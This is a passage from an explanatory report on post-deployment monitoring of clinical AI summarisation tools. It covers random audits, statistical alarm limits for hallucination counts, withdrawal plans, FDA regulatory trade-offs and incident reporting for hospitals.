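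Retesting is fairly cheap once a test set exists. Building and validating the test set for Hyperscribe took 919 hours of clinicians' time, but testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing. Developers can also use the test to check whether a cheaper model is good enough. When Hyperscribe's developers moved simpler steps to smaller models, they cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% and the median score stayed at about 95%. But a quarter of the notes scored 81% or less, so a stable median doesn't rule out serious errors. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the tool.

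### Why user reports are not enough

Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Among people who rated summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% approved. Half of the summaries that Stanford sampled contained two or more unsupported claims. The samples are different, but users probably approved of many summaries without noticing the errors in them.

A fall in complaints can misleadingly suggest that an assistant has improved, as feedback at Saint-Luc shows. Physicians gave negative ratings to 22 of 815 answers (2.7%) in the pilot. In routine use, the hospital received 100 negative ratings for about 20,000 user messages (0.5%). The rate fell because people had mostly stopped rating answers. Positive ratings fell too, and the negative share of all ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's higher rate came from keen volunteers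 who knew that researchers were watching.

Hyperscribe's feedback is ambiguous for the same reason. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, though there were only 107 comments in all. Shah, Hines and colleagues attribute the fall to repairs, and they did fix several faults that users had reported. But users may also have grown tired of reporting the faults that remained.

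User reports are worth collecting because a clinician may notice a kind of error that nobody thought to test for, but the reports can't show how often errors occur. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues likewise think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

### Auditing a random sample

Griot and colleagues suggest sampling conversations at random and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. For drafts that clinicians sign, the hospital should keep the unedited draft, the signed document and a copy of the chart as it stood at the time, so that a reviewer can tell the model's errors from the clinician's.

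| Unedited draft | Signed document | Chart | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 2.5 mg | Apixaban 5 mg | Apixaban 5 mg | The clinician corrected an inaccuracy |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg | Apixaban 2.5 mg | Apixaban 5 mg | A residual error |
| Apixaban 5 mg | Apixaban 2.5 mg | Apixaban 5 mg | The clinician introduced an error, or knew of a change missing from the chart |
| No drug reaction | No drug reaction | Reaction to cefazolin | A residual omission |

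Comparing only the draft and the signed document would miss both residual errors, because the clinician left the text unchanged.

A pre-visit summary has no signed version, so reviewers can only compare it with the chart. Shah and colleagues also suggest tracking how often users open the source documents, because they expect people to check less as they become used to AI text. Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it carefully, but a steep fall in how often users open them would be a warning that they may be checking less.

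A clinician who takes 17 minutes to read a summary and its chart would need just under six hours a week to read 20 of each. An LLM judge could check another 80 summaries for unsupported claims, and the hospital could use the clinician's findings to check whether the judge was still reliable. The hospital should sample randomly within each group, but it could include extra patients with long records or from departments that have just gained access. It would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

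### When the count should raise an alarm

ChatEHR's summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations, so a batch of 100 should contain about 73. The count will vary by chance. If hallucinations occur independently, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Here that is √73, or about 8.5. A common rule in quality control sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean:

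73 + 3 × √73 ≈ 98.6

The hospital would therefore raise an alarm at 99 hallucinations. The table shows how often a single batch would reach that number.

| True average per summary | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.73 (no change) | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 55% |
| 1.10 | 86% |

With weekly batches, the rule would give a false alarm about once every nine years. It would usually detect a 50% increase in errors within a week but would probably miss a 10% increase. Pooling ten weeks of results would raise the chance of detecting the smaller increase to about one in three.

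This limit is too strict if errors cluster in certain summaries, as ChatEHR's do. One difficult record can add five or six hallucinations to a batch, so the count varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution. A standard model for clustered counts that fits ChatEHR's unsupported claims has a variance about three times the mean. If hallucinations cluster to the same degree, the standard deviation is √(3 × 73), or about 14.8, and the limit rises to 118. A hospital that kept the limit at 99 would have a false alarm in about one batch in 20, or two or three a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

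The wider limit also misses more real problems, catching a 50% increase in only about a third of batches. With batches of 400 summaries, the limit would be 381 and the chance of catching the same increase would be about 95%. A hospital should calculate the limit from its own results, using the same judge throughout. It should also investigate an unusually low count, since the judge may have stopped working properly.

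Some problems show up in the incoming data before they affect the error count. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for changes in those data and for a decline in performance. If the number of pathology reports per patient suddenly halved, the hospital could look for a fault in loading the reports without waiting for clinicians to notice that information was missing.

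The alarm only detects change, so a tool that produced 73 hallucinations every week would never set it off, even if 73 was far too many. The hospital therefore also needs a maximum acceptable rate. The count also gives a misspelt clinic name the same weight as a fatal dose. One case of serious harm should trigger a review whatever the count, because more patients would have to be hurt before the number was statistically convincing, and a single case can expose a fault that affects many patients.

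### Pausing and withdrawing a tool

The hospital should decide in advance what each warning sign will lead to, as in this example for the anaesthetists' tool.

| Event | First action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A summary contributes to serious harm or a near miss | Switch off that use the same day and look for other affected patients | Clinical safety officer |
| A data source stops loading | Hide summaries that depend on it | Head of IT |
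| The error count passes its limit | Have two clinicians check the errors within two working days, and restore the previous version if they confirm the rise | Head of anaesthesia |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Return to the previous version or to shadow deployment | Head of IT |
| The developer stops supporting the tool | Start the removal plan | Named executive |

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* calls for a plan to remove a failing system safely, which should also cover a company going out of business. For a chart tool, the plan has to cover summaries that clinicians have already read. If the hospital finds a version left out drug reactions, it needs to know which patients had summaries from that version and whether anyone copied the text into a note. If summaries stay out of the chart, as in UCLA Health's trial, a separate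 log would let investigators find the affected patients.

Clinicians also need enough time to review charts without the tool. If a clinic has used the time saved to add appointments, its physicians will not have time to read the charts themselves when the tool is switched off. Managers may then hesitate to withdraw it, even if they know it is faulty.

### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

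The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper asks whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics identifies three kinds of monitoring in the paper: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and checking for drift. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this work, and how to handle updates made by the model's developer rather than the device maker.

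Companies and their advisers have good arguments for easing requirements before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would benefit from lighter requirements, says that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict and that any serious manufacturer will do it anyway. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues that traditional review before sale is insufficient because some AI devices become unpredictable only in use. It proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and to take account of controls after sale. It also asks the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment provides reliable evidence.

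Shadow deployment could settle part of the dispute, but it can't show how clinicians respond to the output, so some uncertainty would remain at release.

Clinicians have reason to worry about who would do the monitoring. The AMA wants oversight based on risk, and provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya reports. If the agency approved devices on less evidence but left hospitals to find the errors, clinicians would take on extra work and possibly extra liability. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates." Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

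*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also submitted comments. For patients, the main objection to the trade-off is that monitoring detects an error only after someone has been exposed to it. If a tool writes 600 summaries a week, about as many as ChatEHR did in late 2025, and clinicians thoroughly review 100 of them, the other 500 don't get a thorough review.

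| Summaries with a serious error | Time until the sample is 95% likely to include one | Serious errors in all summaries by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 weeks | 18 |
| 0.1% | 30 weeks | 18 |

The last column is the same in both rows because it depends only on the share of summaries that clinicians review. It equals 3 divided by that share, so if they reviewed one in ten, about 30 serious errors could occur before one was likely to turn up. Many of these would do no harm, because the clinician would notice them or the decision wouldn't depend on them. But if reviewers recognised only half the serious errors, the figures in this column would double.

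Eighteen or 30 errors might waste a few hours if the tool flags charts for a second look, but could kill several people if it adjusts insulin doses. If the FDA accepts less evidence at first, it could require a fixed sampling rate and let permission lapse when a company stops reporting results. Patients should also know that a tool is still under evaluation, because most want to know when AI is involved in their care.

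### Reporting incidents

A chart tool can contribute to an injury without anyone realising it. If the anaesthetist gave cefazolin after reading a summary that left out the 2019 letter, the hospital might record an allergy error and never mention AI. Incident forms should therefore include a question about whether anyone used an AI summary. If someone did, the hospital should attach the summary, the model version, the user's request and a list of the documents that loaded to the report, because the same request could produce a different summary later.

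Saint-Luc's project team sorts reports as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings, giving priority to wrong clinical reasoning and failures to retrieve information. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a report of serious harm needs review before the next meeting.

A hospital may see a particular failure only once, while others using the same product see it too. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers could report AI-related risks (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). Shared reports could show, for example, that a new version omits outside letters at several hospitals. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can expose the fault before it injures anyone.

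Incident reports, like ratings in a chat window, cover only what people notice and have time to write up, and nobody knows how many summaries the reporting hospitals produced. Ten reports about one product and two about another might mean only that the first has more users. Incident reports are best for discovering new kinds of failure, and random audits can then measure how common those failures are.

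### Reducing review for one task

A hospital that wants clinicians to check less should start with a narrow task whose errors it can measure. Screening for infections after surgery is a good candidate, because the question is fixed and the patient's treatment doesn't wait for the answer.

In the earlier invented example, a tool flagged 180 charts per 1,000 operations, and 18 of those patients had infections. Suppose the software could also close 90 of the 180 flags as clearly negative. At 15 minutes a chart, this would save the specialists 22.5 hours.

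Before letting the software close charts without review, the hospital should have specialists keep reviewing every flagged chart without seeing which ones the software would close. After about 3,300 operations, they would have reviewed 300 charts that the software would have closed. If none contained an infection, the true infection rate among such charts would probably be below 1%, which means at most about one more missed infection per 1,000 operations. The tool already missed two in the example, so the hospital would have to decide whether the reduced review work was worth a possible third. It should also have a second specialist reread some of the charts, because an infection that the first one overlooked would make the software look safer than it is.

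If the hospital goes ahead, it should still audit a random share of the closed charts. Auditing a third of them would take 7.5 hours per 1,000 operations and leave a net saving of 15 hours. By the same calculation as before, the software could miss about nine infections before the audit was 95% likely to find at least one of them.

The hospital should restore full review if the audit finds more missed infections than the agreed limit, or if one missed infection leads to serious harm. It should do the same when the model changes, when surgeons start documenting wounds differently, when the tool moves to a new kind of surgery, or when the audits stop. One named person should be able to restore full review immediately and investigate afterwards, because an unnecessary return to it takes only staff time. The hospital also has to keep enough trained reviewers to resume full review.
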